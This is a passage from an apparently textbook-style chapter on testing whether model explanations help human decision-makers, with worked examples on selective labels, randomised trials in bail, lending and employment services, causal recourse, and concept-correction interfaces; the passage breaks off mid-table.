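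6. **What would count as failure.** Write this down before the test, starting with the smallest improvement worth having. Suppose the merchant decides that an explanation must cut regret by at least one percentage point to justify building and maintaining it. If the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.5 to 0.6 points, the explanation has failed. If it runs from −1 to 3, the test was too small to tell, and calling that "no effect" would be a mistake.

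The team should also reject the explanation's content if the placebo does about as well and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful difference. The hardest case to settle in advance is an explanation that reduces regret only because analysts follow the model more often. The merchant might get the same benefit more cheaply by widening the range of scores that its software handles automatically, so the team should compare the explanation with that option before paying analysts to read it.

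## Measuring the effect in live use

An explanation that does well in a careful test can still fail in daily work. In a test, analysts have time for each order, and the researchers already know which orders were fraudulent. At work, orders pile up on busy days, and analysts skip whatever they can. Their pay may also discourage them from looking at the explanation, as it did in Chan's loan experiment. Whether an order was fraudulent may become clear only months later, or never.

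People also respond differently to a model as they get used to it. Raji and Liu (2025) formalise three reasons for this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. People may follow a model more if they see its output in most cases, because they like to work the same way each time. They may respond less once it gives more warnings than they can handle, or once they have seen it make mistakes. An experiment that shows the output in only half the cases, or uses a more accurate model, may therefore measure a different effect from the one in live use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

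Some professionals hardly respond to predictions. In a randomised field experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) found that arbitrary differences in the predictions barely changed experts' decisions. Explaining a score that people ignore is unlikely to help them unless the explanation also tells them something about the case.

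### Selective labels

Because of selective labels, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This can make a harmful explanation look successful.

Suppose a lender randomly divides its applications into two groups of 100. Officers see the model's score for every application, but they see an explanation in only one of the groups. In each group, 80 applicants would repay a loan and 20 would default.

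| | Without explanation | With explanation | Can the lender see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 62 | 46 | Yes |
| Approved and defaulted | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Refused, would have repaid | 18 | 34 | No |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 12 | 16 | No |
| Default rate among approved loans | 11.4% | 8.0% | Yes |
| Total mistakes | 26 | 38 | No |

Officers who saw the explanation made 12 more mistakes, even though the default rate fell from 11.4% to 8%. They made 4 fewer bad loans but turned away 16 more people who would have repaid. A lender who looked only at the default rate might wrongly conclude that the explanation worked, and collecting more data of the same kind would only strengthen that belief.

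### How randomisation solves part of the problem

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that the lender can work out the difference of 12 without knowing any of the hidden numbers. They designed their method to compare decisions with and without an AI's recommendation:

1. For each case, choose at random whether the decision-maker sees the AI's output, and store the output either way. The two groups will then be alike on average, even in the number of people who would default.
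2. Make sure the output can affect the outcome only through the decision. For example, officers shouldn't tell applicants what the model predicted, because applicants might then behave differently.
3. Set the cost of approving a bad loan at 1 and the cost of refusing a good one at ℓ.
4. Score each case as 1 if the officer approved it and the applicant defaulted, −ℓ if the officer approved it and the applicant repaid, and 0 if the officer refused it.
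5. Subtract the average score without the output from the average score with it. A positive result means that the output made decisions worse.

This works because both groups contain the same number of good applicants, apart from chance differences. If officers in one group approved 16 fewer of them, they must have refused 16 more. Let *B* be the share of cases that officers approved and that ended in default, and *G* the share that they approved and that ended in repayment. Using 1 for the group with the output and 0 for the group without it:

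Difference in cost = (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>) − ℓ(*G*<sub>1</sub> − *G*<sub>0</sub>)

If both mistakes cost the same, ℓ is 1 and the difference is (0.04 − 0.08) − (0.46 − 0.62) = 0.12, or 12 more mistakes per 100 cases. In general, the difference is −0.04 + 0.16ℓ, which is negative when ℓ is below 0.25. The explanation would therefore be worth having if a default cost the lender more than four times as much as refusing a good applicant, which is quite possible.

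With enough data, the lender can find the exact difference in cost between the two groups, but not the total cost in either. For example, it could learn that one group made 12 more mistakes than the other, but not that the totals were 38 and 26.

The lender can put only upper and lower limits on how well the model would do alone, because no applicants received the model's decisions. Suppose the model would have refused 20 of the applications that officers approved without the explanation, and that 15 of those applicants repaid and 5 defaulted. The model would make 10 more mistakes than the officers on these applications. Suppose it would also have approved 10 applications that the officers refused. It would make 10 fewer mistakes than the officers on these if all the applicants would have repaid, and 10 more if all would have defaulted. In total, the model alone would make between 0 and 20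 more mistakes than the officers. This range is narrower when the model would approve fewer of the applications that officers refused.

### The pretrial study

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a person's first hearing after arrest, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. In about half the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The hidden outcome is what people who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

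The data covered 1,891 first arrests. According to counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. But seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes, whether the outcome was a new crime, a new violent crime or a missed court date.

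Ben-Michael and colleagues call these estimates relatively precise. But if about a quarter of the people released on a signature bond committed a new crime, a simple comparison of this size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Their adjustment for the details of each case should narrow that somewhat, but the trial could still have missed a useful improvement.

The bounds on how the recommendation would have performed alone were more informative, and showed that it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. When the outcome measured was new crime, the judge did better than the recommendation if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better.

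These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Raji and Liu point out that only one judge took part. That judge saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases, and so may have paid less attention to it than if it had appeared in every case. An earlier test found no sign that one case affected the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that it may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

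The method also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended if released on a signature bond, even if they would have paid the bail and offended anyway. This problem doesn't arise with loans, because a refused applicant can't default.

### Randomising only the explanation

The pretrial experiment tested a recommendation. To test an explanation, a team should show the prediction in every case and randomise only whether the explanation appears. The software should compute and store every explanation, including the hidden ones, so that the team can compare cases with and without a visible explanation where the same features are listed.

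In the fraud queue, orders are scored using the payoffs set out earlier, in dollars per $100 of order value: 300 for an approved fraudulent order, −80 for an approved genuine order, and 0 for a declined order. The merchant adds the cost of analysts' time, including escalations, and compares the two averages. It doesn't need to find out which declined orders were genuine, because every declined order scores 0.

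Live use also allows a much larger trial. If every order were worth $100 and analysts performed as they did in the second fraud experiment, the merchant would need about 14,000 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a saving of $3.40 per order (one point of regret). At 400 orders a day, the trial would take 70 days. It would need more orders if their sizes varied, but the analysts would be reviewing these orders anyway.

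Randomising order by order can understate the benefit of explanations, because analysts might apply what they learn from them to orders without one. For example, an analyst might learn from the explanations that warnings about new devices are usually false alarms, then use that knowledge on every order. Randomising by analyst avoids this but needs many analysts.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. This lets a team separate the immediate effect of an explanation from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose that in week eight, analysts who see the explanation for the first time save $2 per order compared with those who have never seen it, but analysts who have had it since week one save only $0.50. The immediate effect is $2, and habituation has removed $1.50 of it. More training,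 or showing the explanation in fewer cases, might then help more than rewriting it. The team can also compare analysts who have just lost the explanation with those who never had it, to see whether using it changed how well they decide without it.

The design needs at least two people for each time period, so five periods need at least ten people. With only three analysts, the merchant could instead alternate each analyst between several weeks with the explanation and several weeks without it, varying the order between analysts.

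### Explanations at an employment service

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, randomised explanations at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor has to assess their risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. A model gave each person a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which the counsellor could keep or change.

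The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw the score and rating. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by SHAP. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the person's risk most.

Wan and colleagues then looked for a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed. Using data from the centres without explanations, they found that the model associated a college education with higher risk, whereas counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

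Among 5,728 cases the model rated high, explanations that didn't mention college education reduced the accuracy of the final rating by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 6.4). Explanations that did mention it reduced accuracy by a further 10.4 points (4.5 to 16.3), for a total of about 14.

Wan and colleagues argue that the list drew counsellors' attention to the feature they disagreed with and away from others. For example, a counsellor who sees "college education" as a reason for a high rating might lower the rating because they think graduates find work easily, and give too little weight to the person's age. Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors changed the rating. But the explanations may have influenced which ratings they changed, so this breakdown is less reliable than the main comparison.

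The experiment has one great strength. The researchers could see who was still unemployed a year later, whatever the counsellor had decided, so they had no selective labels. (Help from the counsellor could still have changed the outcome.)

The study's main weakness is that it randomised only six job centres. There are just 20 ways to choose which three get explanations, so even if those three had all done worse than the other three, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20. The published margins of error appear to treat the cases as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The pandemic also began during the experiment and may have changed who found work. The study is a good reason to look for such conflicts in other systems, but the 14-point figure may not apply elsewhere.

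Conflict with a person's beliefs isn't always harmful. If the counsellors had been right about graduates, the same list could have helped them catch the model's mistakes.

### Explanations in lending

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports an experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that showing the factors did not substantially change how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. Evaluators refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. The gains came from a fairly small set of cases, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

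According to Lu, the useful overrides came when evaluators noticed that the algorithm's factors seemed to contradict each other or didn't fit the case. At the employment service, the conflict was with the counsellors' general belief about graduates. An inconsistency in the case itself may be a better reason to overrule a model, though the two experiments differ too much to establish that. Counting wrongful refusals also requires knowing or estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the result depends on how well the researchers did that.

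*1 + 1 > 2?* describes another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Neither explanations alone nor a large amount of information alone helped evaluators improve on the machine's decisions. With both, evaluators achieved a significantly lower default rate than the machine alone. This result is encouraging, but the default rate can also fall because people refuse more good applicants, as the example of 100 loans showed.

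### From silent running to full use

A team can introduce an explanation in four steps, shown here for the fraud queue:

1. **Run it silently.** For a few weeks, compute and store an explanation for every order without showing it. Check that it is ready in time, refers to the current model and passes the faithfulness checks on live orders. Look for features that raise the score in orders that analysts tend to approve anyway, because these may cause the kind of conflict that Wan and colleagues found.

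2. **Pilot it.** Let one or two analysts use it for a week or two, and watch them work. This should reveal confusing wording and slow screens. It can't measure the benefit, because the sample is small and the explanation is still new to them.

3. **Randomise it.** Fix the length of the trial, the costs and the rules for removal before it starts. Allow the same time for outcomes to arrive in both groups. At the employment service, the researchers collected outcomes 18 months after the experiment ended.

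4. **Expand it, but keep a comparison group.** If the explanation passes, show it for 90% of orders and hide it for a random 10%. At 400 orders a day, this gives about 10,000 comparison orders in a working year, enough to detect a difference of about $3 per order under the same assumptions as before.

### What to log

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, recommends keeping records of the algorithm's outputs along with descriptions of how advisers used them. For the fraud queue, each decision needs the following record:

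| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The order's random group, and the versions of the model and explanation program | An update during the trial could otherwise look like an effect of the explanation |
| The score and explanation exactly as shown, or as they would have appeared | The team may not be able to reproduce them later |
| Whether the analyst opened the explanation, and for how long | An unopened explanation and an unhelpful one need different fixes |
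| Time taken, including any escalation | Reading time is part of the cost |
| The action, and any earlier choice the analyst changed | This shows where the explanation might have had an effect |
| The reason for an override, from a short list with space for a note | The analyst may know something the model doesn't |
| The outcome, its date and its source | "No dispute yet" is different from "genuine" |

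The team should compare orders by their randomly assigned group, not by whether the analyst opened the explanation. Analysts will probably open explanations more often for difficult orders, so those orders could contain more mistakes even if the explanations helped. The opening rate is still useful for judging whether a benefit is plausible. If analysts open only one explanation in ten, each one they open would have to save $34 on average to produce an average saving of $3.40 per order.

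### When to remove an explanation

For the fraud queue, the thresholds could be:

- **At any time:** switch the explanation off if it describes the wrong order, refers to an old model or reveals another customer's data. One confirmed case is enough, and it should stay off until someone fixes the cause.
- **During the trial:** stop early only if costs are higher with the explanation by a margin that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. This sounds too lenient, but a team that checks every week for ten weeks at the usual 5% level has about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm.
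- **At the planned end:** remove the explanation if the 95% interval for the saving, after reading time, lies entirely below $3.40 per order. If the interval includes $3.40, extend the trial once by a length fixed in advance. If the average saving is still below $3.40 after that, remove the explanation.
- **After expansion:** repeat the comparison each year with the 10% of orders that have no explanation, and apply the same $3.40 threshold. Repeat it sooner after a major change to the model or the queue.

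After the team removes an explanation from the analyst's screen, the software should still record the reasons for any decision the law requires the organisation to explain.

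## Moving from an explanation to an intervention

People use explanations to decide what to change as well as how to judge a case. A list of the reasons for a prediction shows only which facts the model used to make it. Changing those facts may not change the outcome itself, even though the list can look like a list of things to fix.

### A strong predictor that changes nothing

Suppose an employment service uses a model to predict who will still be out of work in a year. One input is how often people log in to the service's job portal in their first two weeks. Of 1,000 new claimants, half have good computer skills and half have poor ones, but the service doesn't record this.

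| Computer skills | Log in often | Log in rarely | Still out of work after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Poor | 100 | 400 | 60% |

Assume that logging in has no effect of its own, so the percentages in the last column apply to both frequent and rare users. Of the 500 people who log in often, 80 + 60 = 140 will still be out of work, or 28%. Of the 500 who log in rarely, 20 + 240 = 260 will be, or 52%. Logins are a good predictor, and a faithful explanation will list them.

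A caseworker who sees "rarely logs in" as a reason for a high score might tell the person to log in more. If everyone followed this advice, a model using only logins would predict a 28% chance of being out of work for all 1,000 people. But logging in more would not improve their prospects, so 40% would still be out of work.

Teaching computer skills might help if the skills themselves explain the gap. The model has no input for skills, so its explanation can't show whether such teaching would help. An explanation can also understate the effect of something that works, as Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) show in *FADO*. If a course gets people more interviews, and the interviews get them jobs, a model with interview data may give the course almost no weight.

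Researchers make this mistake too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings from published papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. Standard attributions don't support that claim about the model, let alone a claim about what changing the feature would do in the real world.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

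In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission could have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

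The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients. The team could have corrected the asthma problem but was unable to tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive care.

A readable rule exposed the problem, but people needed to know how hospitals treated asthma to see why the rule was dangerous. "Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" would have been a faithful explanation. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as correct for a health insurer, though not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under usual care, but a doctor is deciding what care to give.

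### Three questions and the evidence they need

| Question | What the answer describes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model predict this? | *f*(*x*) − *f*<sub>base</sub>, the gap between this prediction and a reference prediction | The model and the case |
| What change would alter the prediction? | A feasible case *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) | The same, plus the changes that are possible |
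| What change would alter the outcome? | The average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) among people like *x* | A randomised trial, or past data and causal assumptions |

*Y*(1) is the outcome if a person receives help, such as a course, and *Y*(0) is the outcome if they don't. Only the last question requires an estimate of what causes the outcome. A team can answer the other two by running the model, though the team may also need to know how changing one input would affect the others.

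*CAS* (2026), which contrasts the first and last of these quantities, lists the assumptions behind a causal estimate. In the employment service, they would mean the following:

- "The course" means much the same thing for everyone.
- Among people with the same recorded details, those who took the course were otherwise comparable with those who didn't.
- Some people of each kind took it and some didn't.
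- The analysis allows for effects on other people. If vacancies are scarce, a graduate of the course may simply take a job that another claimant would have got.

The second assumption fails if keener people are more likely to sign up for the course and the service doesn't record how keen they are. Random assignment solves that problem, but it doesn't address the shortage of vacancies.

### Changing the prediction

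A counterfactual shows how a person's data would have to differ for the model to make a different prediction, but the designer has to restrict it to feasible changes. Age can't fall, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and a longer account history also means an older applicant. With these constraints, a counterfactual guarantees that the current model would give a different answer if the applicant's data matched it exactly. The guarantee may not hold after the model changes, and it doesn't apply to the actual outcome, such as whether the applicant repays a loan.

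A single nearest case may also be a poor guide when the person has several ways to change. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, propose measuring how often changing one feature would work:

μ<sub>j</sub>(*x*) = the share of feasible changes to feature *j* that produce the desired prediction

In one example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the number of loans to two or zero would lead to approval, but reducing it to one would not, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

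Lenders in the United States often use attributions to choose the reasons they give on refusal notices. Cheon and colleagues tested this practice on data from 5,842 consumers. A simple model refused 56.1% of them. Among those refused, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% had no feasible way to gain approval. Cheon and colleagues then listed the four features with the highest attributions for each refused person. No listed feature could reverse the refusal by itself in 77.3% of the lists made with SHAP and 92.7% of those made with LIME.

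Part of that failure was unavoidable, since 59% of the refused applicants had no such feature to list. Among the 41% who did, SHAP identified at least one for 55% and LIME for 18%. Responsiveness scores identified one for all of them, but this follows from the scores' definition and doesn't show that applicants who receive the scores get more loans.

The scores can also mislead because they omit the size and direction of the change. In another dataset, one applicant who was using 99% of their available credit could have gained approval by cutting this to 66%, but not by cutting it to 55%. Another could have gained approval only by earning less. A lender shouldn't give applicants advice like that, but it should report the result to the engineer because it reveals a fault in the model.

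### Advice that also improves the outcome

Algorithmic recourse is advice to an affected person on how to get an unfavourable decision reversed. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish advice that changes the prediction from advice that changes the underlying facts. Their example is a hospital that turns away visitors whom a model classifies as probably having Covid. Cough drops might hide the symptoms and get a visitor in, but the visitor would be just as infectious.

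Ordinary causal recourse looks for the cheapest action *a* that is likely to change the model's answer, allowing for its effects on other inputs. Improvement-focused recourse replaces the model's answer with the real outcome:

- **Causal recourse:** P(*f*(*X*<sub>after</sub>) = 1, given *x* and do(*a*)) ≥ γ
- **Improvement-focused recourse:** P(*Y*<sub>after</sub> = 1, given *x* and do(*a*)) ≥ γ

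Here do(*a*) means that the person carries out the action, and γ is the required probability of success. In a simulation of hiring programmers, applicants who followed counterfactuals or causal recourse only had to improve their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for example by posting more often. The original model then accepted them, but the changes almost never made them better qualified. Under improvement-focused recourse, applicants had to get a degree or gain experience, which takes far more effort.

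Advice that works for one person can stop working when many people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, simulated what happens when the organisation refits its model using data from people who took the advice. In a college-admissions example, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual or ordinary causal recourse, but didn't fall for those who had followed improvement-focused recourse.

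The 80% figure shows what can happen, but it isn't a forecast. The researchers chose settings in which changing a symptom of ability took less effort than changing a cause, and they assumed the causal relationships rather than establishing them. They also construct an example in which advice to get a degree backfires, even though a degree does help. The people who follow the advice are weaker on average than earlier graduates, and if they make up 20% of the new training data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

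Improvement-focused recourse can guarantee people a minimum chance of acceptance. If an action gives them a probability γ of succeeding, and the model accepts anyone whose predicted probability of success is above a threshold *t*, their chance of acceptance is at least (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is 90% when γ = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5. The guarantee requires that there are no unmeasured common causes and that the organisation has a correct causal graph, showing what affects what, which few organisations have.

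An organisation that can't support this guarantee can still avoid recommending cosmetic changes, and it can put an expiry date on any promise to honour its advice. Even with such advice, people still need accurate reasons to contest a refusal, and those reasons may include things they can't change, such as their country of origin.

### Showing treatment effects beside risk scores

A caseworker with one place on a course needs to know whom it would help most, and a risk score alone doesn't show this.

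| | Risk without the course | Risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Ben | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

Ranking by risk score puts Ana first, but Ben would gain much more from the intervention. Showing each patient's expected reduction in risk beside the score would make this clear, provided the estimates were causal. The same condition applies to the sepsis tool described earlier, which showed doctors the predicted risk under each treatment plan. If doctors gave one plan mainly to sicker patients, a model that doesn't fully account for this will make the plan look harmful.

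A randomised trial can estimate the average effect among people like Ben, but not the effect on Ben himself. Even for the average, a trial needs about 170 people like Ben in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%. To detect a two-point change, as in Ana's case, it needs about 6,500 people like her. The screen should therefore show a range, or one average for a broad group, instead of a precise figure for each person.

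FADO, the program by Flaxman and colleagues, is designed to estimate the effect of changing each feature, using an ordinary table of past data. They trained it on artificial datasets in which they knew the true effects. On new artificial datasets of one type, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP.

FADO did much worse on a real marketing experiment, in which a retailer had randomly chosen who received an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. The researchers added a "leak" column, a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing this column couldn't make anyone visit the site, but SHAP ranked it first and FADO estimated a large effect for it. FADO's estimate for the e-mail itself was close to zero, below the effect measured in the experiment. FADO could help a team decide which causes to investigate, but a caseworker shouldn't use it to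 decide what to do.

### Correcting the model's concepts

A person can also correct something the model got wrong about the case. A concept bottleneck model makes this possible. Like the drowsy-driver system described earlier, it first recognises named concepts, such as "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird, and bases its answer on those alone. If someone corrects a concept, the model recalculates the answer.

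Corrections work well when they come from the dataset's own labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used true concept values as corrections, which improved accuracy for most versions of the model but not all. On a large set of images, corrections in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%, fixing 41% of the wrong answers and changing less than 3% of the right ones.

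Real people gain less. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent e-mails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of support.

| | No support | Model's answer | Answer and concepts | Answer and concepts people could correct |
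|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In both tasks, letting people correct concepts raised their accuracy by at most one percentage point over only showing them the concepts. People who judged birds were right 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't, but they chose when to make changes, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure the effect of correcting. In the e-mail task, the corresponding figures were 82% and 83%.

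About a third of the people who could correct concepts never did. The rest had an accuracy of 86% on birds, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that this group may have been more motivated, but reply that excluding the same kind of people made no difference for e-mails. That is some evidence that the group wasn't better in general, but careful people may have a larger advantage on an unfamiliar task.

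The main obstacle seems to be that people leave most errors alone. Of the concepts that the model got wrong, they changed 33% for birds and 22% for e-mails. Judging whether a bird's chest has stripes is also easier than judging whether an e-mail creates "time pressure". A team should therefore choose concepts that people can check at a glance, and point them to the few that would change the model's answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits the number of corrections and measures how much accuracy improves within that limit, which would be a sensible test to run before involving users.

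People also change concepts out of curiosity. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts' changes were almost evenly split between correcting errors and exploring what the model would do. The screen needs separate buttons for "this is wrong" and "what if?", or the organisation may later retrain the model on people's experiments as if they were corrections.

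### Constraining or editing the model

Some faults affect every case, so correcting cases one at a time wastes effort. Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features. Experts can view each contribution as a graph, then delete or redraw it. The model had again learned that asthma lowers risk, and that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain do too.

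The model adds up its contributions in log-odds. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3 to a patient's total of −2.5, which is a 7.6% risk of death. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −2.2, a 10% risk. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 9%, it would admit this patient only after the edit.

Deleting the term removes asthma from the prediction, but an asthma patient without intensive care is at higher risk than average. Experts could instead set the contribution to +0.5, which gives a predicted risk of 15.4%. The +0.5 would have to come from medical knowledge, because the hospitals' data contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The edited model may also look less accurate on past data, where asthma patients did survive more often. A team that accepts only edits that improve the accuracy score could therefore reject an edit that would prevent deaths.

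Alternatively, an engineer can add a constraint and refit the model. The pneumonia model showed risk falling after the age of 100, probably because the training data included so few patients of that age. Caruana's remedy was to require that predicted risk never fall with age. A similar rule would stop a credit model from giving applicants better scores for lower income. Someone who knows the subject has to approve each constraint, because the refitted model will follow it even if it is wrong.

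Large neural networks have no separate asthma term to delete. Researchers can change a network's weights or internal activations, but Orgad and colleagues point out that simpler methods, such as rewriting the prompt or further training, often steer language models better. They recommend comparing any edit with those methods and checking that it works in varied conditions and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

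### Who may change what

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that an explanation can't reliably lead to action unless the design names what people may change, who may change it, and how the change spreads through the system. A developer might alter the training data, for example, while a doctor might want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain the model. For the employment service, the design could look like this:

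| Who | What they may change | What they need first | How the change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | A wrong fact in one person's record | Proof, such as a certificate | The model rescores that person at once, and the log keeps the old value |
| Caseworker | One person's risk rating, or the help they receive | A written reason and, for the course, trial results for similar people | Only that person's case changes; the model's score stays the same |
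| Engineer | An input, a constraint or a term in the model | Before-and-after results on past cases, and the manager's approval | Every new score uses the new version |
| Manager | The score that counts as high risk, and who can take the course | The cost of each mistake and the trial results | All new cases follow the new rule from a fixed date |
| Manager | Which approved version of the model is in use | A report of a serious fault | The software restores the earlier version and lists the people affected |

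The table also prohibits caseworkers from entering false logins to lower someone's score, and engineers from changing one person's rating.

Suppose the explanation for a claimant lists "rarely logs in" first. The caseworker checks that the figure is right, because the claimant may have two accounts. If it is right, the caseworker asks why the claimant rarely logs in, rather than telling them to log in more. If the reason is poor computer skills, the caseworker can offer the course. When several caseworkers report the same reason, the engineer can propose adding computer skills as a new input, and the manager decides whether collecting that information is worth the time.

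If the course works, it could eventually recreate the asthma problem by making poor computer skills look like a sign of low risk. To prevent this, the service has to record who received the course and when, and the engineer has to estimate what each recipient's risk would have been without it.

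## Feeding outcomes and corrections back to people and models

Once an organisation records its decisions and their outcomes, staff can learn when the model tends to be right, and engineers can retrain the model on the outcomes and on people's corrections. Most experiments on explanations have given people no chance to learn, which may be one reason for the disappointing results. Retraining can teach the model its own mistakes if the data include decisions it influenced.

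### Explanations with and without feedback

Outcome feedback means telling the decision-maker afterwards what the right answer was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI. Only 10 gave outcome feedback in any condition. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so people had little chance to learn which of the AI's reasons tended to accompany correct answers.

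Berger and colleagues measure synergy, which is how much better the person and the AI do together than whichever does better alone:

*g* = (combined score − better single score) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people alone get 70% right, the AI alone gets 80%, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Synergy is then −0.3 if people with the AI get 77% right, and +0.3 if they get 83%.

| Studies | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
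|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model. For explanations without feedback, the whole interval is below zero, so the evidence for negative synergy is fairly strong. For explanations with feedback, the interval includes zero, so the true average could be slightly negative. The estimated difference between the two is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

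These results are correlational, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. For example, they may have used more tasks in which people outperform the AI, where combining the two tends to work better even without feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result never changed. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out the combined effect of several factors or the effect of one that nobody recorded. The 24 effect sizes also come from at most ten studies. For these reasons, 0.60 is not a reliable estimate of what a team would gain by adding feedback to its own system.

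Learning is still a plausible explanation. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants gradually learned to side with a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Most studies report only an average over all cases, which mixes people's early mistakes with whatever they learned later.

Feedback at work is often slower and less complete than in an experiment. Fraud analysts who learn only from disputed charges will probably become too strict, because they rarely hear about the genuine orders they declined. The merchant can correct this by having senior analysts investigate a random sample of orders, as suggested earlier, and sharing the results with the analysts who made the decisions. A useful message would be "You overrode the score on 20 orders because the new device looked harmless, and you were right about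 15." Unlike an overall accuracy figure, this helps the analyst judge when to override again.

### Whether to teach people or suit what they know

If an explanation includes a feature that people misread, they will make mistakes now, but hiding the feature will keep them from learning what it means. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically. In its model, an algorithm chooses which features a person sees, and the person combines them using their own beliefs about how much each one matters.

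In their example, a doctor can use three tests to predict a patient's risk. The true weights of the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the true weight of test *i* and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the doctor's belief, the average squared error is

Error = Σ<sub>shown</sub> (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>i</sub>)² + Σ<sub>hidden</sub> *a*<sub>i</sub>²

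Hiding a test deprives the doctor of the information it would have provided, but showing it introduces errors if the doctor misjudges it. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once.

| Tests shown | Error for the first patient | Error for each later patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
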